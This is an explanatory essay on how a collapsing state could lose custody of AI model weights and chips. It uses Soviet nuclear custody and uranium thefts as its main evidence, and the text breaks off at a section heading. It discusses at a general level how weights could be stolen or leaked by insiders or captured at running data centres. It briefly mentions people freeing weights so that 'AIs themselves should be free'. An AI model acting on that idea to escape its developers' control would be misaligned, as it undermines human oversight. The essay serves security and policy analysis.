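# State collapse and the spread of AI model weights and computing hardware

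## What is guarded, who guards it, and what state collapse means

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models keep most of them secret, and they depend partly on governments to do so. Police respond to break-ins, courts punish employees who steal, and armies keep other armies away. If the state that protects a model's owner stopped working, the model and the machines that run it could end up with a criminal group, a militia or an opportunistic government that wanted them.

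Governments faced a similar question in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union broke up and Western officials worried about "loose nukes", then the term for Soviet nuclear weapons or materials outside reliable control. Much of the evidence on what happens to guarded things when a state fails comes from that episode. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because a model is a file and can be copied.

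### Weights, training and compute

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that make up the model. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts the numbers so that later outputs are a little less wrong. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as massive matrices, or grids of numbers. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions.

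Training and inference both need compute: specialised chips, servers, power and cooling. Inference now needs more of it than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers let models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer, with large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret and lets people use it only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

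*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would go for the weights first. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that expense and the data collection and engineering behind it. The thief still needs compute to run the model and its architecture, the layout of its calculations, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Thiergart points out that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

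According to Nevo and colleagues, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. A few portable hard drives can hold that much, although the size also helps a company notice or block an unauthorised copy. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know, and every copy works as well as the original. To steal a chip, a thief has to carry it off, and then needs matching servers and electricity to use it and cannot copy it. The record of export controls, the laws that restrict what companies may send abroad, fits this difference. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

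Companies also guard know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers this know-how. Companies can't lock it up as a single file, because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and a brief conversation can pass some of it on. Engineers who flee a collapse therefore take some of it with them, whether or not they mean to.

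### Encryption and its limits

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret number, called a key, and nobody can practically unscramble the file without it. A key takes up a few dozen bytes, so a company that encrypts its stored weights has something much smaller to guard. RAND's list of measures includes a key management system, which stores all the keys and controls who may use them. For the highest level of protection, RAND adds a rule against any back-up route to a key. Under that rule, if the only copy of a key disappeared along with its holders, the encrypted weights would be useless to everyone, including the owner.

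Encryption protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. Chips have to read the actual values to calculate with them, and *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that the weights stay unencrypted in chip memory for as long as the model is in service. Confidential computing uses hardware to stop other software, even the cloud operator's, from reading that memory, but it leaves the contents unencrypted and slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Most inference runs without it, according to *CLOAKLM*. RAND also warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker who can physically reach the machines, because the attacker can wait for a legitimate user to unlock them.

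An armed group that seized a running data centre with its staff still inside would have a far better chance of obtaining the weights than one that found servers without power. Chip memory loses its contents when the power fails, which leaves only the encrypted copy on disk, and the decryption keys may be in another city.

Encryption may also weaken. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a report by the news outlet Axios about what AI companies told the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service. Their claim falls short of a demonstration, but a thief can keep an encrypted file for years and read it if the encryption is broken later.

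### Where the copies are

Jain and colleagues write that during training, weights stay in a few tightly managed clusters of machines. A single cluster can still be spread across several sites. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, works with its main cloud provider, Amazon, on Project Rainier, which Anthropic describes as hundreds of thousands of chips in several US data centres.

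Once a model goes into service, developers rent chips from cloud companies to keep up with demand and load copies of the finished weights onto machines at many sites. The developer controls the software, while the cloud company owns the building and the hardware. Claude, for instance, is sold through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic runs it on three makes of chip. All three cloud companies have data centres in many countries, so the police who would answer an alarm at one of them may work for a different government from the one that regulates the developer.

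Governments hold copies too. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so a model that runs on one must have its weights stored there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network and also serves researchers from the other weapons laboratories. The US military also uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said that about 90 percent of that work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that the department wanted several models to avoid depending on one. That policy puts more companies' models on government networks.

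Some copies have been much less well guarded. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

### Who protects them

Custody means physical and organisational control over a dangerous item, including who may move or use it. Several parties share custody of AI models. The developer's staff decide who may access the weights, log what they do, and watch for insiders, meaning people with authorised access who steal or help others steal. The cloud operator secures the building with guards, locks and visitor lists. Government agencies guard their own networks. The police back up the private guards and can themselves be backed up by the army.

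Some of these protections would outlast a government for a while. Disk encryption and hardware limits on how fast data can leave a room would still work without police. Private guards and security engineers would stay only while they felt safe and their employer could pay them in money that still had value. Police response, prosecution and military defence would end with the state.

The strongest protection depends most on government. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. The leaders ranked a national deterrence strategy as most important, meaning clear government policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle state-backed attackers, and they want governments to share secret intelligence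 about threats and help vet staff. A failing state could do little of this. Other states would take its threats to retaliate less seriously, and it might have no one left to do the vetting.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues rank attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and define a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Rough size of one operation |
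|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but starts with access |
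| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop most of the attacks in its class, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim a system can do this. In 2024 RAND judged that companies could not yet achieve SL5 and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. In 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were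 between SL2 and SL3.

RAND built the scale for a world with working governments, which limits its use for studying state collapse. The study estimates the odds that each class of attacker could carry out each kind of attack. It gives the most capable states a 20 to 40 percent chance of taking over a facility by military force, and everyone else 20 percent at most. Those odds take into account whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given deterrents such as likely retaliation. A militia in a country without a functioning government has much less retaliation to fear. It also fits poorly into the ranking of attackers, since it may have no competent hackers but control the road to the data centre.

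A second assumption is that the state attacker is foreign and works in secret. Nevo and colleagues say that companies would find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services are known to operate domestically. RAND's example of open force is also domestic. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Myanmar's army had not collapsed, but the case matters because the soldiers belonged to the force that would normally protect the data centres.

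### Four kinds of breakdown

State failure is the loss of a government's ability to pay, command and protect the people who guard its assets. A government can lose one of these abilities and keep the others, so the kind of breakdown affects what happens to a model.

When a state breaks up into successor states, most guards may stay at their posts, but it becomes unclear whose orders they should follow and who owns what they are guarding. The Soviet Union is the main historical case. A coup attempt by hardliners failed in August 1991. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union at an end. President Mikhail Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, and the Soviet parliament formally dissolved the state the next day. Fifteen successor states took its place. The Soviet armed forces had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and the country also had large stocks of fissile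 material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that is the hardest ingredient of a nuclear weapon to obtain. In an AI version of this breakup, the data centre might end up in one new country, the keys in another and the company's headquarters in a third.

Foreign occupation replaces one organised power with another. Of those who might seize a site, an occupier is best placed to use what it finds, because it can keep the electricity on, detain the engineers and bring its own experts. It has reason to capture the site intact, while the company has reason to erase its copies of the weights before the troops arrive, if it gets enough warning. RAND suggests that foreign militaries might attack strategically important frontier AI models, just as a nuclear power plant in Ukraine has already been attacked.

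In a civil war, control varies from one district to the next and can change within days. A government may survive in the capital and still be unable to send police to a data centre two hours away. Fighting also cuts power lines and network cables, which makes the hardware less useful to whoever holds it. A militia might seize the hardware as part of a plan, or looters might take it for the copper.

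Severe disease weakens a state even when no enemy attacks it. The borders and laws stay the same, but guards, engineers and police fall ill, die or stay home to look after their families. Tax revenue drops, and wages arrive late or not at all. Security would probably decay slowly because nobody would update the software or supervise the staff. An unpaid insider would be more likely to steal than an armed gang, though potential thieves would also be ill.

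### Where opinions divide

Few authors have written about state collapse and AI models together. The four views below draw on work about nuclear custody, model security and open-weight models, and each has its own supporting evidence.

- Guarded things leak when a state weakens: insiders stole Soviet uranium and plutonium, and a file is easier to carry than either.
- Custody can survive the state that set it up, as it did for Soviet warheads.
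- Looters gain little, because people who seize advanced weapons, laboratories or data centres in collapsed states usually lack what they need to use them.
- Theft would change little, because anyone can already download capable open-weight models.

These views differ on four points. The first is whether security would fail, on which the stolen uranium and the guarded warheads are conflicting evidence. The second is whether thieves could run a model if they stole it, since that takes chips, power and skill. The third is which criminals, militias or governments could get a closed model and would want it enough to try, when open ones are free. The fourth is whether anyone could stop a leak in time, or undo it once copies were circulating.

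## The case that guarded things leak: stolen Soviet uranium and plutonium

On 15 December 1991, ten days before Gorbachev resigned, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviet Union had 25,000 nuclear weapons and did an excellent job of guarding them, keeping control of 99 percent, it could still lose as many as 250. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), a collection of declassified papers, opens with this forecast.

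The forecast turned out wrong for warheads. Graham Allison, a former US assistant secretary of defense, points out in *Good News from the Russian Front* (Allison, 2021) that nobody has found a Soviet weapon outside Russian control. But thieves did steal uranium and plutonium, and those thefts are the main evidence for expecting guarded things to leak when a state weakens. Allison's *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal* describes the years after the collapse as a time of chaos and corruption when, as people said, "everything is for sale". Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, calls the theft of bomb material "an ongoing reality" in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013).

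The RAND study by Nevo and colleagues describes how thieves might take AI model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should guard chips and weights much as they guard the ingredients of weapons. Neither predicts that a collapsing state's AI models would leak.

### Why Soviet security failed

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched above 20 percent is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent.

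The Soviet Union protected this material mostly by controlling people. Many nuclear workers lived in closed cities, which outsiders could enter only with a permit. The secret police watched the staff, and closed borders kept everyone in the country. Plants kept their accounts on paper, largely to show they had met the production plan. In November 1994 the US embassy in Moscow reported "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear sites. Its cable, which the National Security Archive published, explains that Soviet security had relied on police restrictions across the whole society and on isolating the materials and the specialists. The sites themselves lacked the protections that American sites had.

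A plant can manage without door alarms as long as people are too afraid to steal and thieves have no buyers. After 1991 the borders opened, the secret police lost much of their control, and inflation eroded the wages of people who had been well paid. On 30 July 1993 the minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's two nuclear weapons design centres, had not received their July salaries. Conditions were no better in June 1995, when the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee warned the Security Council of a "catastrophic decline in real incomes" at Arzamas-16 and wrote that specialists there were "driven to desperation".

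*Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are* (Lunev, 1995) cites a Russian newspaper report that unpaid workers at Arzamas-16 went on strike that same month. Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also describes a television broadcast in which the head of the security service toured a nuclear site, praised its steel doors, and then stood outside in front of a broken window. Some of Lunev's other stories, especially those about lost warheads, are doubtful.

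The letters describe the weapons centres, but most of the thefts that investigators could trace happened at research institutes, fuel plants and naval stores. The letters are therefore good evidence of the pressure on staff across the industry, but weaker evidence of who responded by stealing.

### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, his duties included weighing HEU, accounting for it and handing it out to research teams. Smirnov told his story in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview for American television whose title gets his first name wrong.

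Smirnov had lived from paycheck to paycheck but could still plan six months or a year ahead. In 1992 prices outpaced his salary. After reading a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, he decided to do the same. The plant wrote off about 3 percent of the uranium it processed as unavoidable loss. Smirnov worked carefully, lost less than that, and kept the difference. Between May and September he carried it home, 50 to 70 grams at a time. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag. By the end he had 1,538 grams of 90 percent enriched uranium in a jar on his balcony.

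Smirnov had no buyer. He planned to walk around Moscow, look at the nameplates of foreign and Russian firms, and drop hints. He hoped for $500, about two years' salary, to replace a 40-year-old refrigerator and an old gas stove. On 9 October he was waiting for a train to Moscow, with the uranium in his bag, when he ran into some drunken neighbours who had stolen batteries from their factory. Police arrested all of them together. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a slightly different version, in which police suspected Smirnov himself of taking equipment. In both versions, the police were not looking for uranium. A judge gave him three years' probation.

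The theft got past the plant's accounts because the thief kept them.

### The naval thefts, Munich and Prague

The next theft came to light in July 1993. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*, two naval servicemen took HEU from a storage facility at the Andreeva Guba base, near Murmansk in Russia's far north-west. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of every serious case from the former Soviet states, puts the amount at 1.8 kilograms, enriched to 36 percent. Security forces noticed that fuel rods were missing and arrested the men, and no buyer appears in the record.

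That November, thieves stole submarine fuel containing 4.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent from the Sevmorput naval shipyard, also near Murmansk. They kept it for seven months. Then the brother of one suspect asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker told the authorities.

In the Munich case, the buyer worked for the German state. On 10 August 1994 Justiniano Torres Benítez, a Colombian, landed on a Lufthansa flight from Moscow with 560 grams of mixed-oxide reactor fuel, which contains uranium and plutonium. Frontline's *Munich* gives the plutonium content as 363 grams. Police arrested Torres and two Spanish middlemen. Arthur Allen of the Associated Press reported from their trial that German undercover agents had conceived the deal and offered the equivalent of £170 million for enough plutonium to make a bomb. The court still sentenced the three to between three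 years and four years ten months. The broadcaster RFE/RL relayed German press accounts of a letter from Moscow. According to the letter, Torres paid $2,000 in June for a two-gram sample and collected about 400 grams at the start of August, from a Moscow scientist through several middlemen.

On 14 December 1994, an anonymous caller told police in Prague to look in a parked car, where they found 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 87.7 percent. It was the largest seizure of nearly bomb-grade uranium outside Russia. Potter and Sokova think the uranium probably came from a research institute in Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, but in their entry they don't date the theft or identify the thief or a buyer. Six months earlier, undercover police in the Bavarian town of Landshut had bought less than a gram of uranium with exactly the same enrichment. The Landshut sellers seem to have been offering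 a sample from the stock that ended up in Prague.

Potter and Sokova list ten cases from 1992 to 1995. In most of them, an employee driven by money troubles stole the material alone and was bad at selling it. By their account, Andreeva Guba was the only case in which the material was recovered because someone noticed it was missing from the stock. In the other nine, police relied on stings, informers and luck. Police made two of the recoveries, at Podolsk and of a cache of plutonium in the German town of Tengen, while investigating something unrelated.

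### Sukhumi, where the state did collapse

Bunn observes that the known thefts of nuclear material "have not occurred in the midst of political turmoil", and blames complacency more than chaos. This finding is awkward for an argument about collapse, but it also suggests that guarded material can leak without a complete breakdown of order. Smirnov's plant was open and guarded, and there was no fighting. The state had lost only the ability to pay him properly, which was enough to lead him to steal.

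Bunn's tally includes cases that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and some well-documented thefts that governments did not confirm. It leaves out the one case that involves a civil war. The Vekua institute in Sukhumi, a city in Georgia's breakaway region of Abkhazia, had about 2 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium on its books in 1992. Fighting then closed the site to inspectors. A Russian team got in in 1997 and found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone. Potter and Sokova report that Georgia never notified the IAEA. An institute official first said that only 655 grams had disappeared and that Poland had recovered it. A year later, the official said that the total might have been 2 kilograms or more. Neither Georgia nor Poland has acknowledged recovering anything.

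The Sukhumi material is also the only confirmed loss in Potter and Sokova's table that nobody recovered. That may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if police catch clumsy thieves in working countries and nobody catches thieves in a war zone.

### What seizures leave out

The IAEA has kept a database of stray radioactive material since the 1990s. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), governments reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the agency could not determine the intent behind another 1,120.

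Most of these incidents have little to do with bombs. Only 14 percent involved nuclear material, and many of the rest concern lost medical or industrial sources and contaminated scrap metal. The IAEA's 2019 fact sheet lists 12 trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium over 25 years. Most involved grams, but the agency saw signs that some sellers were offering samples of larger stocks.

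These numbers don't measure how much thieves took, because they count seizures, which are thefts that failed at the last step. A sale goes unrecorded if the smuggler delivers the material and the buyer keeps quiet, and the IAEA says it does not know how many deals succeeded. Reporting is also voluntary. Russian officials have variously denied that any weapons-usable material was stolen, counted 23 attempted thefts of nuclear material, and counted 52 thefts. Other errors exaggerate the problem. Newspapers often reported low-enriched uranium as bomb material, and some Russian analysts suspect that their government invented or altered one of the larger cases, a 3-kilogram seizure in St Petersburg, to have something to report.

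Even the total seized differs between sources. For 1993 to 2001, Potter and Sokova calculate a total of 8.73 kilograms from the IAEA's list, while a Stanford University database recorded over 40. Potter and Sokova's own table also comes to more than 40, but 18.5 kilograms of that are from an alleged plot in the Chelyabinsk region, which the security service said it had stopped before anything left the plant.

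According to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, the Stanford team thought that authorities recover only 30 to 40 percent of what thieves take. If 40 kilograms is the recovered part, thieves took 100 to 133 kilograms, and 60 to 93 kilograms are still missing. But the recovery rate is itself a guess. Scientific American's *The Real Threat of Nuclear Smuggling* (1996) compares the trade with drug smuggling. It says police seize at most 40 percent of the drugs entering the United States, and calls it foolish to believe that they stop more than 80 percent of nuclear smuggling. But Smirnov had only a list of nameplates, while drug smugglers have millions of customers and established routes, which weakens the comparison.

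Weighing what is left in the stores would not show how much was stolen either. The United States, which kept far better records than Russia and did not collapse, still officially reported 2.8 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of HEU unaccounted for. Bunn thinks waste and overestimates of past production, rather than theft, very likely explain these gaps, but says the accounting was too poor for anyone ever to be sure.

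### Sellers without buyers

Sceptics reply, with a good deal of evidence, that the black market was mostly police dealing with amateurs. Smirnov never met a customer. The Sevmorput thieves kept their uranium for seven months and were caught when they asked for help selling it. According to Potter and Sokova, the buyers in most of the 1992–95 cases were undercover police or intelligence agents. The Munich sting caused a political scandal in Germany. The Los Angeles Times' *German Spy Chief Under Fire Over Alleged Plutonium Sting* (1995) reported that parliament had summoned the chancellor's intelligence coordinator over whether German agents had posed as rich foreign buyers and so encouraged the smuggling they were supposed to prevent. If agents had not offered to buy the plutonium, it might have stayed in Russia.

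Without the sting, the plutonium might have stayed in Russia. But the sting, though unwise, was also an experiment. Agents with a convincing story and a promise of money drew 363 grams of plutonium out of Russia within months. The suppliers did not know that the buyer was fake, so a real one could presumably have had it on the same terms. Weak demand kept this material from doing harm, so the lack of harm is little evidence that it was well guarded.

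The sellers whom police caught were also the most likely to be incompetent, since they approached strangers. Potter and Sokova suggest that professionals may have run a second, "invisible" market, but they found only hints of it and no clear evidence. The clearest sign of a real buyer came in June 2011, when Moldovan police arrested six people who had 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium and said they could supply nine kilograms for $31 million. Bunn writes that this case appears to have involved a genuine buyer, who got away.

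Still, more than thirty years have passed and nobody has exploded a bomb made from stolen Soviet material. So far as the public knows, the thefts did no damage on the scale people feared, which weakens them as a warning.

A lack of buyers is less reassuring for AI models than for uranium. A uranium thief who finds no buyer is left with the material, but someone who copies a model's weights can post them online without needing a buyer. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that employees might do this because they believe everyone should have access to the technology, or that AIs themselves should be free. Such employees would have a motive even if they were still being paid, but a state collapse would remove the threat of prison.

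### From fissile material to chips and weights

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy starts by distinguishing great powers from rogue actors, their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Rival great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments have to keep dangerous capabilities away from them, as they have tried with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

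In practice this means controlling inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", because few companies can make the chips, they are physical objects, and the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient of each chip, inspectors would check that recipients still had the chips, and the chips could report their location and shut down if their authorisation was not regularly renewed.

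For weights, they borrow measures used to protect weapons secrets: limited access, staff vetting, programmes to catch insiders, and warnings from intelligence agencies. They call for less security than RAND's SL5. They want weights to be safe from well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but say that keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also think a public leak may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, which would probably keep the weights to itself. Once weights are public, they are "irreversibly proliferated", including to people who want to build biological weapons.

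Their paper uses the Soviet collapse to argue for cooperation. Unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia threatened everyone until the United States paid to help secure them, and they suggest that Washington should now encourage China to safeguard its chips out of the same self-interest. They do not discuss what would happen to AI models if a government fell apart, though the licences and inspections they propose would stop once officials were no longer working.

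Of everything in the uranium cases, the insider threat applies most closely to AI companies. Smirnov had authorised access, a motive his employer could not see, and control of the records that might have exposed him. Thiergart estimates that most frontier companies in 2025 still fell short of SL3, the security level meant to stop insiders. An AI company can at least prevent staff from controlling the logs that track their own access, which Luch failed to do with its uranium accounts.

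Stolen nuclear material is a poor analogy for stolen model weights in terms of quantity. An expert quoted in Scientific American estimated that a bomb takes 3 to 25 kilograms of enriched uranium or 1 to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Smirnov's jar and Torres's suitcase both held too little, so a bomb-maker would have had to find several such thieves and combine their stock. Someone who wants a model needs only one thief and one complete copy of its weights.

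### The odds of at least one leak

This difference changes Cheney's calculation. He multiplied 25,000 weapons by the 1% that might escape to get 250, because each lost warhead added to the danger. With a file, the first loss does most of the damage, at least if the thief publishes it or sells it on, so the figure to estimate is the chance that at least one copy gets out.

Suppose a developer's weights are at *n* sites and each has a chance *p* of leaking during a crisis. One site holds with probability 1 − *p*. If the sites succeed or fail independently, all of them hold with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

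1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 50 sites has a 1 percent risk of leaking the secret in a crisis, the chance that at least one site leaks it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. This is with every site achieving the 99 percent success rate that Cheney called an excellent job.

| Risk at each site | 10 sites | 50 sites | 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

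The number of sites matters about as much as the quality of the guards. Cutting the number of sites from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of a leak from 39 to 10 percent, but developers have been adding sites as they rent more data centres to serve customers.

The assumption that sites leak independently is doubtful. In a collapse, the same inflation hits every guard's wages, and one power cut or mutiny can affect many sites at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the state collapses, that each site then has a 20 percent chance of leaking, and that no site leaks otherwise. The average risk per site is still 1 percent (5% × 20%), but the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent, compared with 39 percent if sites leak independently, because all the leaks now happen in the same rare disaster. Someone judging the risk before any crisis should find this mildly reassuring.

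Once the state has collapsed, the relevant risk is 20 percent per site. If the 50 sites fail independently, a leak is practically certain, and on average ten sites leak. If they all depend on a single weak point, such as one system that holds every decryption key, either all of them leak or none do, and the chance of a leak is 20 percent. The actual chance would be somewhere between those two figures. Losing ten warheads would be far worse than losing one, but once one copy of a file has leaked, nine more hardly matter.

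Nobody has measured *p* for model weights, and the Soviet record gives conflicting hints. Potter and Sokova trace losses firmly to six sites: Podolsk, Obninsk, Elektrostal near Moscow, the two naval stores and Sukhumi. If the risk per site had been 1 percent, six losses would be expected from about 600 sites. The Soviet Union had far fewer sites for such material, so the real risk must have been well above 1 percent. But the same bankrupt state also guarded thousands of warheads that the collapse put at risk, and as far as anyone knows none was lost.

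## The case that custody holds: how Soviet warheads were kept under control

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union ended, its forces still had about 27,000 operational nuclear weapons. Norris's *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* put 20,750 of them in Russia, 4,025 in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 825 in Belarus. Although some of the officers guarding them did not know which country they would be serving by the summer, nobody has shown that any warhead went missing.

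Nikolai Sokov, an arms control specialist, found in a chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais that nuclear control was the last system in the country to succumb to the chaos, suffered less than the others and recovered sooner. By mid-1992 Russia had nearly all the Soviet nuclear assets or was well on the way to getting them. Sokov's judgement covers both weapons and nuclear materials, but it fits the warheads much better, since Smirnov was carrying uranium home from Podolsk that same summer.

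In the same collection, the political scientist Peter Feaver suggests that one reason is that control of nuclear weapons was the symbol of governing authority in the crises he reviewed. If so, an outgoing government will keep the weapons as long as it can, a new one will ask for them early, and both will want the guards to stay at their posts.

### How the army guarded its warheads

The troops who would have fired Soviet nuclear weapons did not normally keep them. A separate body within the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, collected warheads from the factories and stored them. According to Norris, tactical weapons, which were short-range battlefield arms such as artillery shells, mines and torpedoes, sat in bunkers away from their launchers. Guards from a different organisation watched them, so anyone who wanted to fire one needed accomplices in both organisations. Each weapon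 had a serial number and reportedly rested on a sensor that sounded an alarm and alerted central command if anyone moved it improperly. The special trucks used to move the weapons reportedly needed a secret code to run.

A thief who got past all this would still have had trouble setting off the weapon. According to Soviet accounts, every strategic (long-range) weapon had a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming without authorisation, and most tactical weapons probably had one too. Many weapons also had sensors that blocked arming until they detected the conditions of a normal flight, such as a missile's acceleration followed by weightlessness. Norris thought a group with enough time might get round these devices.

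The directorate chose its people carefully and treated them well by Soviet standards. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002), it recruited almost entirely Slavs and usually avoided people from the Caucasus and Central Asia. This discrimination meant that few guards in those regions had relatives in the local independence movements, but it gave no such protection in Ukraine, where most people were Slavs.

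Civilian institutes were much laxer than the army. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who worked on nuclear weapons at the Russian Defence Ministry in the early 1990s, made this contrast in the Associated Press' *How Threat Of Loose Soviet Nukes Was Avoided*. He had an interest in praising the army, but the thefts support his claim. Warheads were also easier to account for than uranium. The Podolsk plant wrote off 3 percent of its uranium as unavoidable loss, while no depot did the same with its bombs.

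### Five ways to lose control

Sokov distinguishes losing the weapons themselves from losing control over their use. He divides these losses into five types and finds that the Soviet Union and Russia experienced at least four between January 1990 and May 1992.

| Type of loss | Soviet or Russian example |
|---|---|
| An outside group captures weapons | Reported attempts at Baku, January 1990 |
| The state breaks up and nobody is sure who owns the weapons | The breakup of 1991–92 |
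| Leaders cannot get orders through, or launch authority passes to the wrong people | The August 1991 coup |
| Officers holding the weapons become able to use them without permission | A near case in early 1992, under a joint command with no clear political master |
| Unauthorised people get into the command system | A partial case in 1992, when missile and bomber officers swore loyalty to Ukraine |

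### Baku, January 1990

Soviet Azerbaijan had nuclear air-defence weapons on its territory when violence broke out in Baku, its capital. The leaders of the opposition Popular Front, a loose movement, did not fully control their followers. Sokov collects three reports of attempts to seize the weapons, but the evidence for all of them is weak.

The best supported account concerns a military airfield. At least three bombers had come to take nuclear weapons to Russia. As they prepared to leave, a crowd of mostly women, children and old men broke through the perimeter and stood on the runway, and people at the base heard that armed men were driving towards it. The officer in charge ordered a bomber's gunner to fire its cannon into the concrete. The fire cut a trench half a metre deep, which the gunner slowly extended towards the crowd until people ran. The aircraft then took off. Sokov's source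 was a participant who spoke anonymously in 1991, and someone from a different agency later confirmed the outline.

The other two reports are unconfirmed. The journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote that nationalists attacked a nuclear storage unit near the city and captured its commander, but that the unit fought them off from trenches it had dug in advance. Leslie and Andrew Cockburn described a 24-hour battle at a naval base that they said held nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts there were any, because the Soviet navy faced no major enemy on the Caspian Sea. He says the two reports may describe the same fight.

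Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who comment on the case studies, judge a close call by whether design or luck prevented disaster. Baku looks bad by that test because, as far as they can tell, the Soviet government had not planned for an uprising in Azerbaijan and improvised the airlift. Moving the weapons to safety also exposed them, since a bomb is easier to reach on a runway than in a bunker.

But the government did learn from it. According to Sokov, the airlift led to a secret withdrawal of tactical weapons from almost every republic, and by spring 1991 they remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) gives a slower timetable, dating the Baltic withdrawals to just after the August 1991 coup and counting ten republics that still had nuclear weapons that September. Both accounts date the withdrawal from Azerbaijan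 to before the coup. The army therefore emptied at least the most dangerous depots before the Soviet state collapsed.

### The launch console, August 1991

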